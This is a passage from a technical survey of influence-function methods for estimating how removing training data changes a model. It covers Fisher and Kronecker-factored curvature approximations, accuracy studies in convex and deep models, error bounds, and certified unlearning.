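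In *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, Lev and Wilson (2024) replace H with the Fisher matrix in the classical estimate and analyse the resulting error. They later published the work as *Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix* (2026). A product with the Fisher matrix needs only first derivatives of the network and takes about as much computation as three runs of the model, compared with four for the Hessian. Their error bound has an extra term for the difference between the two matrices, and this term goes to zero as the training error does. The method also handles penalties that have no derivative at zero, such as the sum of the absolute values of the parameters.

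One experiment used cross-validation to estimate the test loss of a wide two-layer network on census data, leaving out 6,000 examples at a time, about 20% of the training set. The Fisher version followed the trend of the test loss and took about half as long as the Hessian version, which was so unstable that its estimates were useless. The weight decay was only 10⁻⁸, so the Hessian was expected to be hard to invert.

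In another experiment, they traced the predictions of two networks that distinguish planes from cars in CIFAR-10. Both versions gave the same influential training images, and their scores for any image differed by less than 20% of the largest score. That difference is small enough for finding influential images, but it is large compared with a second-order correction, which is only a tenth of the classical estimate for a group with a tenth of the curvature.

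The Approximate Fisher Influence Function is first-order in the weights, since its matrix still includes the removed examples. Its error bounds cover the removal of one example. Lev and Wilson leave higher-order versions to future work.

### Kronecker-factored curvature

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes the Gauss–Newton matrix small enough to store and invert. It ignores curvature between different layers and approximates each layer's block by a Kronecker product:

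G_layer ≈ A ⊗ B

A is the average outer product of the layer's input vector with itself, and B is the same average for the gradient at the layer's outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact block would have a trillion entries. A and B have a million each, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the approximate block. Once we have these inverses, solving for any group or test example takes a few matrix multiplications and no further passes over the data.

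K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs and output gradients are independent. EK-FAC refines this approximation by keeping K-FAC's eigenvectors but replacing each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient along its eigenvector.

K-FAC can make a correction that subtracts the group's own curvature fail. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and there are two training examples. Example A uses only the first input and has an output gradient of 1, while example B uses only the second input and has an output gradient of 0. The true curvature is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. K-FAC averages the inputs and gradients separately, so it assigns 0.5 to each weight. Removing example A subtracts its curvature of 1 from the first weight's 0.5, which leaves an estimated curvature of −0.5 for the retained data. The Newton step then has the wrong sign, and the second-order series diverges.

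Applying K-FAC to the removed group as well doesn't help here, because K-FAC is exact for a single example, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out. A safer option is to subtract the group's contributions from the sums behind A and B and form a new K-FAC matrix for the retained data. This matrix can't have negative curvature, but each group requires inverting the factors again. Another option is to use K-FAC only to speed up an iterative solve with the Gauss–Newton matrix. Heo and colleagues used damped Gauss–Newton and EK-FAC approximations, so a mismatch of this kind may have contributed to the instability they saw when they added Basu and colleagues' correction.

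### How much the quality of the curvature matters

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy each approximation loses. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and calculated classical estimates with five versions of the curvature. For each setting, they retrained with 50 random seeds on each of 100 random halves of the data, about 5,000 retrainings in total. They then measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

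The full Hessian did about as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix or slightly better. The Gauss–Newton matrix without curvature between layers ranked next, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC. The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total drop in rank correlation from the full Hessian to K-FAC in an eight-layer network.

| Simplification | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
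| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignoring curvature between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix was by far the most harmful step, although it accounted for only 3.5% of the error in the curvature. By 1,000 epochs (passes over the training data), it hardly mattered, as we would expect if R shrinks when the model fits its data. The differences between methods were also smaller late in training and larger in deeper networks.

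These results support using the Gauss–Newton matrix for well-trained models and choosing EK-FAC over K-FAC. They come from very small networks without damping and cover only the classical estimate. Hong and colleagues did not test a second-order correction, which may be more sensitive because it uses the inverse twice and needs the group's curvature on the same scale.

*Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that avoid the inverse Hessian. Sindlinger and colleagues derive the simplest version from a sum of gradient products over training, keeping only the products at the final model. Klochkov and Liu compared gradient similarity with Hessian-based similarity on ten factual sentences and their paraphrases, using the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model. The inverse Hessian lowered the similarity between unrelated sentences,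 so the paraphrases stood out more. They attribute this to the inverse Hessian giving less weight to directions that many training gradients share, such as those for general sentence structure. Gradient similarity may still be good enough for ranking examples, but it offers no basis for a second-order correction, which depends on the ratio of the group's curvature to the total.

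## How accurate the estimates are in convex models

The direct way to check these estimates is to retrain the model without each of several groups and compare the true changes with the predictions. This comparison is clean for a convex model because the loss has a single minimum, which every training run reaches if it continues until it converges. Stopping early leaves an error that can be as large as the effect of removing a small group, so Rubinstein and Hopkins used a very strict stopping rule in their 2025 experiments.

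### Choosing groups and measures

The effect of removing a random group is easier to estimate than that of removing a coherent group, whose members resemble one another, for example because they come from one class or one hospital. The gradients in a random group point in many directions and partly cancel, so removing the group moves the parameters relatively little. In a coherent group, the gradients tend to add up, and the group can supply most of the curvature in the directions its members share. Most practical questions concern coherent groups, so testing only on random groups can make an estimate look more accurate than it will be in use.

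Four measures of agreement are common:

- Pearson correlation is 1 if the predictions lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against the true effects, whatever the slope of that line.
- Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares only the order of the groups.
- The slope of a line fitted to the predictions shows whether they have the right size. It should be 1.
- Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and truth, in the units of the effect.

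The table applies them to four sets of invented predictions for five groups whose true effects are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

| Predictions | Pearson | Rank | Slope | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 10 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.4 |

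The predictions in the top row are all half the true effect. Both correlations are still perfect, so the error shows only in the slope and the absolute error. In the second row every prediction is too high by 2, and only the absolute error shows this. The bottom row has the lowest rank correlation but by far the smallest absolute error. Rank correlation matters for choosing which group to inspect first, and the slope and absolute error matter for predicting how much a model will change.

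Correlation among groups of the same size can't show whether the factor 1/(1 − p) improves the estimates, because the factor is the same for every group and so can't change the correlation.

Pooling groups of different sizes has the opposite drawback, since large groups usually have large effects and large predictions. Suppose two small groups have effects of 1 and 2 with predictions of 2 and 1, and two large groups have effects of 101 and 102 with predictions of 102 and 101. The predictions rank the groups in the wrong order within each size, but the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.9998.

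### Good ranking, wrong size

Koh and colleagues trained regularised logistic regressions on five datasets and removed groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They chose the groups to make the classical estimate as inaccurate as possible.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | Largest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | Hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 | 5,000 |
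| Enron | Spam | 4,137 | 3,289 | 1,034 |
| Dogfish | Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 450 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 13,750 |
| CDR | Sentences on whether a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 6,044 |

For each dataset, the model was retrained about 1,700 times, each time without a different group of training examples. Some groups contained examples with similar values of one feature, or from the same cluster of features or gradients. Others were drawn at random, either from one class or from all the data. The remaining 1,200 groups contained examples with large positive or large negative estimated influence on one of six test points. Three of these test points were chosen at random, and the other three had the highest loss.

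The rank correlation between the classical estimate and the true effect ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across all comparisons, which covered test predictions, test losses and self-loss. The estimated sizes of the effects were often badly wrong, and usually too small. Results were similar for test points with typical losses and those with the highest loss.

Some of this correlation must come from group size, because the groups in each comparison differed in size by a factor of up to 100. Two further tests on naturally occurring groups help to separate the effect of size from ranking accuracy. In CDR, each group consisted of the examples labelled by one of 28 simple rules. The rank correlation was 1, but rules that labelled more examples also had more influence. In MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, each group consisted of the examples written by one of 380 crowdworkers. The number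 of examples did not predict a worker's influence, but the rank correlation was still 0.77 to 0.86. Retraining without the 35,000 examples written by the most prolific worker confirmed the direction of the predicted effect.

The Newton step predicted the size of the effects far more accurately than the classical estimate did. Koh and colleagues computed the Newton step for every dataset in the table except MNIST, where it would have taken too long. Its predictions were close to the true effects on Enron, Dogfish and CDR, and somewhat less close on Diabetes. Both estimates leave out third derivatives, so most of the classical estimate's error must come from keeping the removed examples' curvature in the Hessian.

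Stronger regularisation, which lowers the group's share of the curvature, generally raised the classical estimate's correlation with retraining.

None of this guarantees a good ranking, and Koh and colleagues constructed two cases where the ranking fails. In one, they drew 120 training points from two overlapping normal distributions in 60 dimensions. They calculated the parameter change from removing each pair of points, using both the classical formula and the Newton step, and kept the 120 pairs for which the two results differed most in direction. They then solved for a test point on which the two methods' predictions were almost uncorrelated and sometimes had opposite signs. This is possible because the Newton step can rotate the classical estimate as well as lengthen it.

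The other case used copies of four distinct points on two perpendicular axes. The classical estimate had the right sign and was always too small, but the shortfall depended on which point was removed and how many of its copies were removed with it. A small predicted effect therefore did not imply a small true effect.

### Removing up to 60% of the data

Basu and colleagues tested whether their second-order estimate, with the total weight held constant, correlates better with the results of retraining than the classical estimate. They used logistic regression on MNIST and on 10,000 synthetic points with five features and two classes. The groups they removed made up 1.6% to 60% of the training data. On MNIST they removed 500 groups of each size, repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the Pearson correlations.

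For random groups, the gain in correlation was marginal for small groups and large for big ones. On MNIST, the correlation was almost always more than 40% higher once the group exceeded 36% of the data, and more than 55% higher when half the data was removed. These percentages appear to be relative, judging by the wording, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%. With 500 groups, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03, so chance cannot explain gains of this size. However, the gain did not rise steadily with group size.

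When half the training data are removed, the second-order estimate consists only of the term containing H_T, but it correlated much better with the results of retraining than the classical estimate did.

For coherent groups of 100 to 3,500 images of one digit, the gain was at least 15% at every size. If the training set was the full MNIST collection of 60,000 images, the largest of these groups was only about 6% of the data but more than half of the images of that digit. A group's share of the data can therefore be a poor predictor of whether the correction matters.

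The synthetic data show errors in the size of the predictions, which correlation does not measure. With five features and 10,000 points, a random group of 6,000 supplies close to 60% of the curvature in every direction, so the second-order estimate and the Newton step are both close to the classical estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Basu and colleagues found that the second-order estimate was fairly close to the true effect at this group size, while the classical one was far off. Most of that improvement should be in the size of the predictions, and multiplying the classical estimate by n/(n − k) would give nearly the same result without an extra solve.

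On MNIST, removing different random groups of the same size must have reduced the curvature by different amounts or in different directions, because a constant factor can't explain the gain. This is plausible, since the classifier is nearly certain about most digits and a minority of ambiguous images contribute much of the curvature.

These experiments have two main gaps. They focused on a test point that the model misclassified, a case that suits a linear approximation of the loss. They also left out the Newton step, so they don't show how much accuracy the second-order estimate loses by stopping after two terms. In a small neural network, neither the classical nor the second-order estimate correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

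### Many features and few examples

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) studied smaller groups in models with many more features per training example. They used fixed pretrained networks to convert most of their image, text and audio data to lists of numbers, then fitted a logistic regression to the result. This is a common way to reuse a large network, and it keeps the retrained part convex.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples n | Features d | d/n |
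| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film reviews | 40,000 | 512 | 0.01 |
| Cat vs Dog | Photographs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Truck vs Automobile | Photographs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sounds | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 |
| Enron | Spam, from word counts | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 |
| Dogfish | Photographs | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 |

The experiments removed groups containing 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, with 40 group sizes for each way of choosing a group. Some groups were random, and others were clustered around a random example, either in one feature or in overall distance. Each remaining group of k examples was a random half of the 2k examples ranked highest by classical influence on the test loss or test prediction. The experiments measured the predictions and losses on a mixture of random and high-loss test points, and the self-loss.

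On all five datasets in the main comparison, the classical estimate was usually too small, while the rescaled influence function mostly agreed with both the Newton step and retraining. The classical estimate fell short mainly because of the leverage of individual examples. The removed groups were at most 5% of the data, so the factor 1/(1 − p) was at most about 1.05, too small to explain the difference.

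Cat vs Dog is the important exception to the finding that classical scores rank groups well. On this dataset, groups with larger classical estimates sometimes had smaller true effects, and the relationship between estimated and true effects differed with each way of choosing groups. The rescaled estimate, which can order groups differently, remained accurate. For example, suppose the members of one group each have leverage 0.1 and their classical scores total 1.0, while the members of another each have leverage 0.6 and their scores total 0.6. Rescaling changes the totals to 1.11 and 1.50, so the second group now ranks higher.

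This fits Rubinstein and Hopkins's account, in which the classical ranking depends on the examples having similar leverage. The ratio d/n alone does not predict the failure, because Truck vs Automobile has the same number of examples and features but showed no comparable reversal.

Two further experiments measured self-loss while varying either the number of examples or the strength of the regulariser. On IMDB, the classical and rescaled estimates agreed when all 40,000 reviews were used. As the number of reviews fell towards the number of features, the classical estimate became much too small, while the rescaled one remained more accurate. On Dogfish, which has more features than examples, the classical estimate was accurate only under strong regularisation, but the rescaled estimate was accurate at every strength tested.

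The rescaled estimate had visible errors on ESC-50 and on the smallest IMDB samples. Rubinstein and Hopkins present all these comparisons as plots, which show the large differences clearly but don't give a number for the accuracy a user should expect.

### Why the older error bounds are weak

A theorem that bounds the error could replace some of this testing. The older bounds on the Newton step mostly follow one argument. Let m be the smallest curvature of the retained loss at any point and in any direction, G the length of the largest gradient of any single example, and M the fastest rate at which the Hessian can change as the parameters move.

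1. The k removed examples have a total gradient no longer than kG, so the Newton step is no longer than kG/m.
2. If the Hessian stayed constant, the gradient of the retained loss would be zero at the end of the step. The change in the Hessian leaves a gradient of at most ½M(kG/m)².
3. A gradient of that length, in a loss with curvature of at least m, puts the minimum at most ½M(kG/m)²/m away.

The error is therefore at most ½Mk²G²/m³. The m is cubed because the step length is squared, which gives a factor of 1/m², and converting from gradient to distance adds another 1/m. Koh and colleagues prove a bound of this form for the change in a measured quantity.

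The bound requires the curvature to be at least m everywhere, a condition called global strong convexity. Logistic regression does not satisfy it without a regulariser, because the curvature shrinks towards zero as the parameters grow. A regulariser guarantees some curvature everywhere, but m may then be no larger than the regulariser's curvature. If that curvature is λ per training example, the bound grows as 1/λ³.

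In practice λ is small. Koh and colleagues used values between 0.0001 and 0.022. Learning theory suggests that the best λ for prediction is roughly d/n, which shrinks as the dataset grows. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) calculate that the older bound for logistic regression with normally distributed features is then at least of order

k²d/(n²λ³) ≈ k²n/d²

The error bound gets worse as the dataset grows, although the true error shrinks. For 10 examples removed from 100 million, with 1,000 features, the bound is about 10,000, while the parameter change itself is about 0.000001.

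Some versions of the argument use a weaker condition, requiring curvature only near the retrained parameters or on the path to them. Checking it still requires knowing roughly where those parameters are, which is what the estimate is meant to provide.

The bounds on the gap between the classical estimate and the Newton step have a similar weakness. Koh and colleagues show that, leaving aside third derivatives of the measured loss, the Newton-step estimate of the self-loss is at most

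1 + 3s/2 + s²/2

times the classical one, where s is the largest eigenvalue of the unregularised Hessian divided by the regulariser's curvature. If s is 100, the bound allows a factor of 5,151. In their experiments the points formed a narrow curve inside the wide range that the bound permits.

For sums of single-example Newton steps, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) obtained a bound that depends much less on the number of features. It assumes that no example contributes nearly all the curvature in any direction, and that the gradients and curvatures of different examples overlap little. For least-squares regression with normally distributed features, they estimate that the sum differs from the Newton step for the whole group by at most about k√d/n of the largest predicted effect. With a million examples (n) and 1,000 features (d), that is 3% for groups of 1,000 (k). The Newton step is exact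 in least-squares regression, so the sum differs from retraining by the same amount. An earlier bound for the classical estimate applies only when k is below about n/d², which here is a single example.

### A bound that needs only local conditions

Rubinstein and Hopkins removed the need for curvature everywhere in the paper they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Write θ_N for the parameters at the end of the Newton step. Their theorem has three conditions, given here for ordinary distance:

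- Within a distance r of θ_N, the retained loss has curvature of at least c in every direction.
- At every point on the straight line from θ₀ to θ_N, take the change in the retained Hessian since θ₀ and multiply it by the Newton step. The resulting vector has length at most b.
- The ratio b/c is smaller than r.

The retained loss then has a minimum within b/c of θ_N. In a convex model that minimum is θ_T, so b/c bounds the error of the Newton step. The conditions depend only on θ₀ and θ_N, which are available without retraining. The condition on the line is also weaker than a limit on the whole Hessian, because it restricts only the effect of the change on one vector.

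The proof begins like the older one. The gradient of the retained loss at θ_N would be zero if the Hessian had stayed constant, so its actual length is at most b. Along any straight line away from θ_N, the slope of the loss starts at −b or higher and rises by at least c for each unit of distance, so it is positive beyond a distance of b/c. The lowest point in the ball of radius r must therefore be within b/c of θ_N. Since that point is away from the edge of the ball, it is a minimum of the retained loss.

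The single-parameter spam filter is a good test because it has no regulariser and the older bounds do not apply to it. Removing 10 of the 20 spam emails gives a Newton step of −0.556. The retained curvature falls from 14.4 to 9.87 over that step, so b = 4.53 × 0.556 = 2.51. The curvature is at least c = 7.50 within r = 0.35 of the end point, so b/c = 0.335. Because this is smaller than r, the theorem guarantees that the retrained parameter is within 0.335 of the estimate. The true distance is 0.138.

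If all 20 spam emails are removed, no retrained parameter exists. The Newton step is −1.25 and b is 9.8, but the product of r and c is at most about 2.0 for any r, so the third condition fails, as it must. Checking the conditions can therefore reveal a problem that the estimate alone does not.

### How the errors grow with k, d and n

To see what the theorem implies, Rubinstein and Hopkins worked out the errors for logistic regression with independent, normally distributed features. They assume that both k and d are much smaller than √n, and their rates omit constants and logarithms. For random groups,

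Newton step's error ≈ kd/n²

gap between the Newton step and the classical estimate ≈ (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n²

They prove lower bounds that match, so these are the true rates and not merely limits.

A rough calculation explains both. Each example's gradient has length about √d, and the gradients of k random examples add up to a vector of length about √(kd). The curvature is about n in every direction, so the parameters move by about √(kd)/n. The Newton step's error comes from the third derivatives, which are of order n. Multiplying them by the square of this distance and dividing by the curvature gives an error of order kd/n².

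The classical estimate ignores two reductions in curvature: about d/n from the leverage of each removed example, and about k/n in every direction from removing the group. Its relative error is therefore about (k + d)/n, and multiplying this by √(kd)/n gives the gap above. The rescaled influence function corrects the error due to leverage, and the factor n/(n − k) corrects the rest.

When k = 10, d = 1,000 and n = 100 million, the Newton step's error is about 10⁻¹², and the gap between the Newton and classical estimates is about 10⁻¹¹. The classical estimate's error differs from this gap by at most the Newton step's error, so it is also about 10⁻¹¹. The Newton step is therefore roughly ten times as accurate, ignoring constants and logarithms.

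But with so much data, that advantage has little practical value. The parameters move by about 10⁻⁶, so even the classical estimate is wrong by only one part in 100,000. The difference between the estimates matters when d is a sizeable fraction of n, which is outside the range of the proof. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random groups still hold when k and d are a small constant fraction of n. With n = 10,000 in the same example, those rates would give errors of about 10% for the classical estimate and 1% for the Newton step.

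The ratio of the gap to the Newton step's error doesn't depend on n. The table lists this ratio for d = 1,000, for random groups and for the worst group of each size.

| Examples removed, k | Random groups | Worst-case groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1.0 |

For random groups, the Newton step's advantage is smallest when k is close to d. Which estimate is better there could depend on constants that the rates don't specify. The advantage grows again for larger groups, because the group's overall share of the curvature causes a large, predictable error that the Newton step removes.

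For worst-case groups, the advantage disappears when k is d or larger. The removed gradients then point the same way, so the parameters move by up to about k/n. The Newton step's error and the gap are both about k²/n², so the change in curvature as the parameters move reduces accuracy about as much as the removal of the group's curvature. If d is not small compared with √n, Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the limit on k to be the smaller of d and n^(2/3).

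The experiments of Koh and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. The Newton step was accurate on Enron and Dogfish, where even the largest group had fewer members than the model had features. It was less accurate on Diabetes, where many groups had far more members than the model had features. CDR also had many such groups, but the Newton step was accurate there. The groups in these experiments were coherent but not the worst possible, so the worst-case rates may be too pessimistic for them.

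Rubinstein and Hopkins also compared the estimates with retraining on random groups. One test used 65,536 synthetic examples with 512 normally distributed features, and the other used the IMDB reviews. In both, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled influence function were substantially more accurate than the classical and singly rescaled estimates, especially for large groups. The synthetic test is outside the range covered by the proof, because 512 is twice the square root of 65,536. Its result therefore supports the conjecture that the proven result holds over a wider range.

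The rates describe the size of the parameter error but not its direction. An error of a given size may hardly affect one test prediction and badly distort another, so the quantity of interest still needs to be checked even when the parameter error is small.

### Noise in certified deletion

Certified machine unlearning, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, uses error bounds. Most such methods estimate the parameters that retraining would give, then add enough random noise to hide the estimate's error, so that an observer can hardly tell the result from a model that never used the data. Finding the exact error would require retraining, so the methods scale the noise to the best bound available.

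A loose bound therefore makes the model less useful even when the estimate is very accurate. In the method Ayush Sekhari and colleagues published in 2021, the noise grows as 1/λ³, so halving the regularisation multiplies the noise by eight. In the case with 100 million training examples, the older bound is about 10,000, while the worst-case error of the Newton step is about 10⁻¹². Rubinstein and Hopkins hope their analysis will lead to much better deletion methods. The rates alone cannot set the noise level, because they omit constants and assume normally distributed features. A guarantee for a real model would need values of b, c and r that provably hold for its data.

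## Why the estimates fail in deep networks

Basu and colleagues also tried their second-order estimate on a neural network, where it was little better than the classical estimate. The network had two hidden layers of sigmoid units and classified MNIST digits. They removed groups of 10% to 50% of the training data, retrained the network, and compared the true change in a test image's loss with the predictions. Both estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the true changes. The second-order estimate's correlation was only marginally higher, for both random and coherent groups.

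Basu and colleagues suggest that removing so much data changes a deep network too much for a local approximation. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the second-order estimate did well when they removed equally large groups from the training data of their logistic regressions. Uniform underestimation wouldn't lower a correlation, so the estimates must also have been wrong about how the groups' effects compare.

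Damping may account for some of the underestimation. In a direction where the average Hessian has curvature 0.001, the damping of 0.01 reduces the classical estimate to 9% of its undamped value and the second-order correction to 0.8%. The correction therefore has almost no effect in directions this flat or flatter, whether or not it is accurate.

### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the classical estimate for removing single examples. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because a network for it is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from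 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Approximating the inverse Hessian made little difference here, so the approximation was not the main problem.

The next experiments used larger networks. The table gives rank correlations for the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss test image | MNIST, median-loss test image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss test image | The same, without weight decay |
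| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates were generally less accurate for deeper networks, but weight decay had no consistent effect on CIFAR-10. With 40 images, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Choosing the most influential images also makes the method look more accurate than it is. In the small convolutional network, the correlation was considerably lower for training images at the 30th percentile of estimated influence.

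In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier finding to a lack of statistical testing. But they retrained only the final layer, which is a convex problem when the features are fixed, so their experiment provides little evidence about depth. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their correlations also fell sharply as the networks grew, and only the correlation for a small fully connected network was significant.

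Epifano and colleagues also tracked the test loss during retraining. On MNIST it jumped suddenly, which suggests that the network left the minimum it had settled in. They concluded that some of the apparent fragility of influence functions may come from the way researchers check them.

### Where the derivation breaks down

The derivation assumes that training reaches a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, that a smooth path leads from that minimum to the retrained model, and that training involves no randomness. A typical deep network violates all three assumptions.

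Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, either to save computation or to avoid overfitting. If retraining runs for longer, the measured change includes the effect of the extra training as well as that of the removal. Suppose training of the single-parameter spam filter stopped when it gave every email a spam probability of 0.3, instead of the 0.2 that fits its data best. Removing 10 of the 20 spam emails and then training to convergence changes the log-odds by −1.232. Training to convergence on all the data would have changed them by −0.539, so the removal accounts for only −0.693.

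The extra training can easily have a larger effect than removing one example. After training ResNet-50 on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, Basu, Pope and Feizi trained it for two more epochs without removing any images. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on another. For both images, the influence estimates had correlations below 0.15 with the results of retraining.

Large networks also have flat directions, in which the parameters can change without affecting the outputs. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, so doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Without weight decay, the Hessian at a minimum therefore has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. If training stopped elsewhere, the Hessian may also have negative eigenvalues. Damping can make it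 invertible, but adds a penalty on changing the parameters that ordinary retraining does not have.

Flat directions also mean that retraining can reach a different solution depending on where it starts. For example, suppose a model has parameters a and b and two training examples, with losses ½(a + b − 2)² and ½(a − 2)². Training gives a = 2 and b = 0, which fits both examples exactly. If we remove the second example, any a and b that add up to 2 fit the remaining one. Retraining from the trained parameters, called a warm start, therefore changes nothing. Retraining from a = b = 0, a cold start, gives a = b = 1, because gradient descent moves both parameters equally.

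The classical estimate for this removal is zero because the removed example has no gradient at the trained parameters. Every higher-order correction and the damped Newton step are also zero because they are built from g_T. The path θ(t) stays at a = 2 and b = 0 for every t below 1, and the other solutions appear only when the example's weight reaches zero. Derivatives at t = 0, of any order, therefore cannot predict the cold-start result. A similar problem arises in a large network that fits its training data almost perfectly.

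Finally, two training runs on the same data usually give different networks. The random seed sets the initial parameters and the order of the training batches. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var[f]

Here f is the measured loss after retraining, and the expectation is over seeds. A better estimate can reduce the first part but not the second.

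Seed noise limits how well any estimate can correlate with retraining results. Suppose the true effects of different groups have a standard deviation of 0.01, and seeds add noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. Even a perfect prediction of each group's average effect would have a correlation of only 0.32 with the results of single retraining runs. Averaging over 10 seeds per group raises this limit to 0.73, and averaging over 100 raises it to 0.96.

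### Measuring the five gaps

Juhan Bae and colleagues measured how much each problem contributes in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They moved from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps and recorded how much the network's outputs changed at each one:

1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original initialisation and retraining from the trained parameters.
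2. The proximity gap comes from adding the damping penalty, which keeps the new parameters close to the trained ones.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with a similar one that the trained parameters already minimise.
4. The linearisation error comes from replacing the network's outputs with linear approximations and the losses with linear or quadratic ones.
5. The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian product only approximately.

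For each model, 20 random training examples were removed, one at a time. The cold-start runs reused the original initialisation and batch order, which limited noise from the random seed. The table gives the average distance between the model's outputs on the training data before and after each step. Output scales differ between models, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
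| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.83 | 4.44 | 3.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small Transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The first three gaps were much larger than the last two in every neural network. The linearisation error's share of the sum was largest in the Transformer, at only 3%. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the gaps. The linearisation error shrank as they widened the network, and stronger weight decay reduced all five gaps.

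### The question that influence functions answer

Bae and colleagues call the first three differences gaps rather than errors because they come from asking a different question. The influence estimate approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the parameters that minimise

Σ_i D_i(θ) − L_T(θ) + ½λ|θ − θ₀|²

D_i(θ) = ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_i(θ₀) − s_i·(z_i(θ) − z_i(θ₀))

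where z_i is the network's output for example i and s_i is the slope of the loss with respect to that output at θ₀. The first sum, over all the training data, penalises changes to the network's predictions. The middle term lets the fit to the removed examples get worse, and the last term is the damping. In words, the PBRF describes how the network would change if it gave up the removed examples while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

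D_i is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. D_i and its gradient are both zero at θ₀, so the trained parameters are optimal when nothing is removed, even if training stopped early. The second derivatives of the first sum at θ₀ form the Gauss–Newton matrix G. Linearising the response to removal therefore gives (G + λI)⁻¹g_T, the damped classical estimate.

For cross-entropy, using D_i is equivalent to replacing the training labels with the model's own predictions. For the spam filter that stopped at 0.3, this means labeling each of the 100 emails 30% spam, then subtracting the actual losses of the 10 removed emails. Without damping, the minimum is at a spam probability of 2/9, which changes the log-odds by −0.405. The classical estimate of −0.333 is fairly close to this PBRF result but far from the −1.232 that retraining to convergence gives.

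The same pattern appeared in five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The table gives Pearson correlations between the influence estimates and three versions of the true change in test loss.

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
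| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

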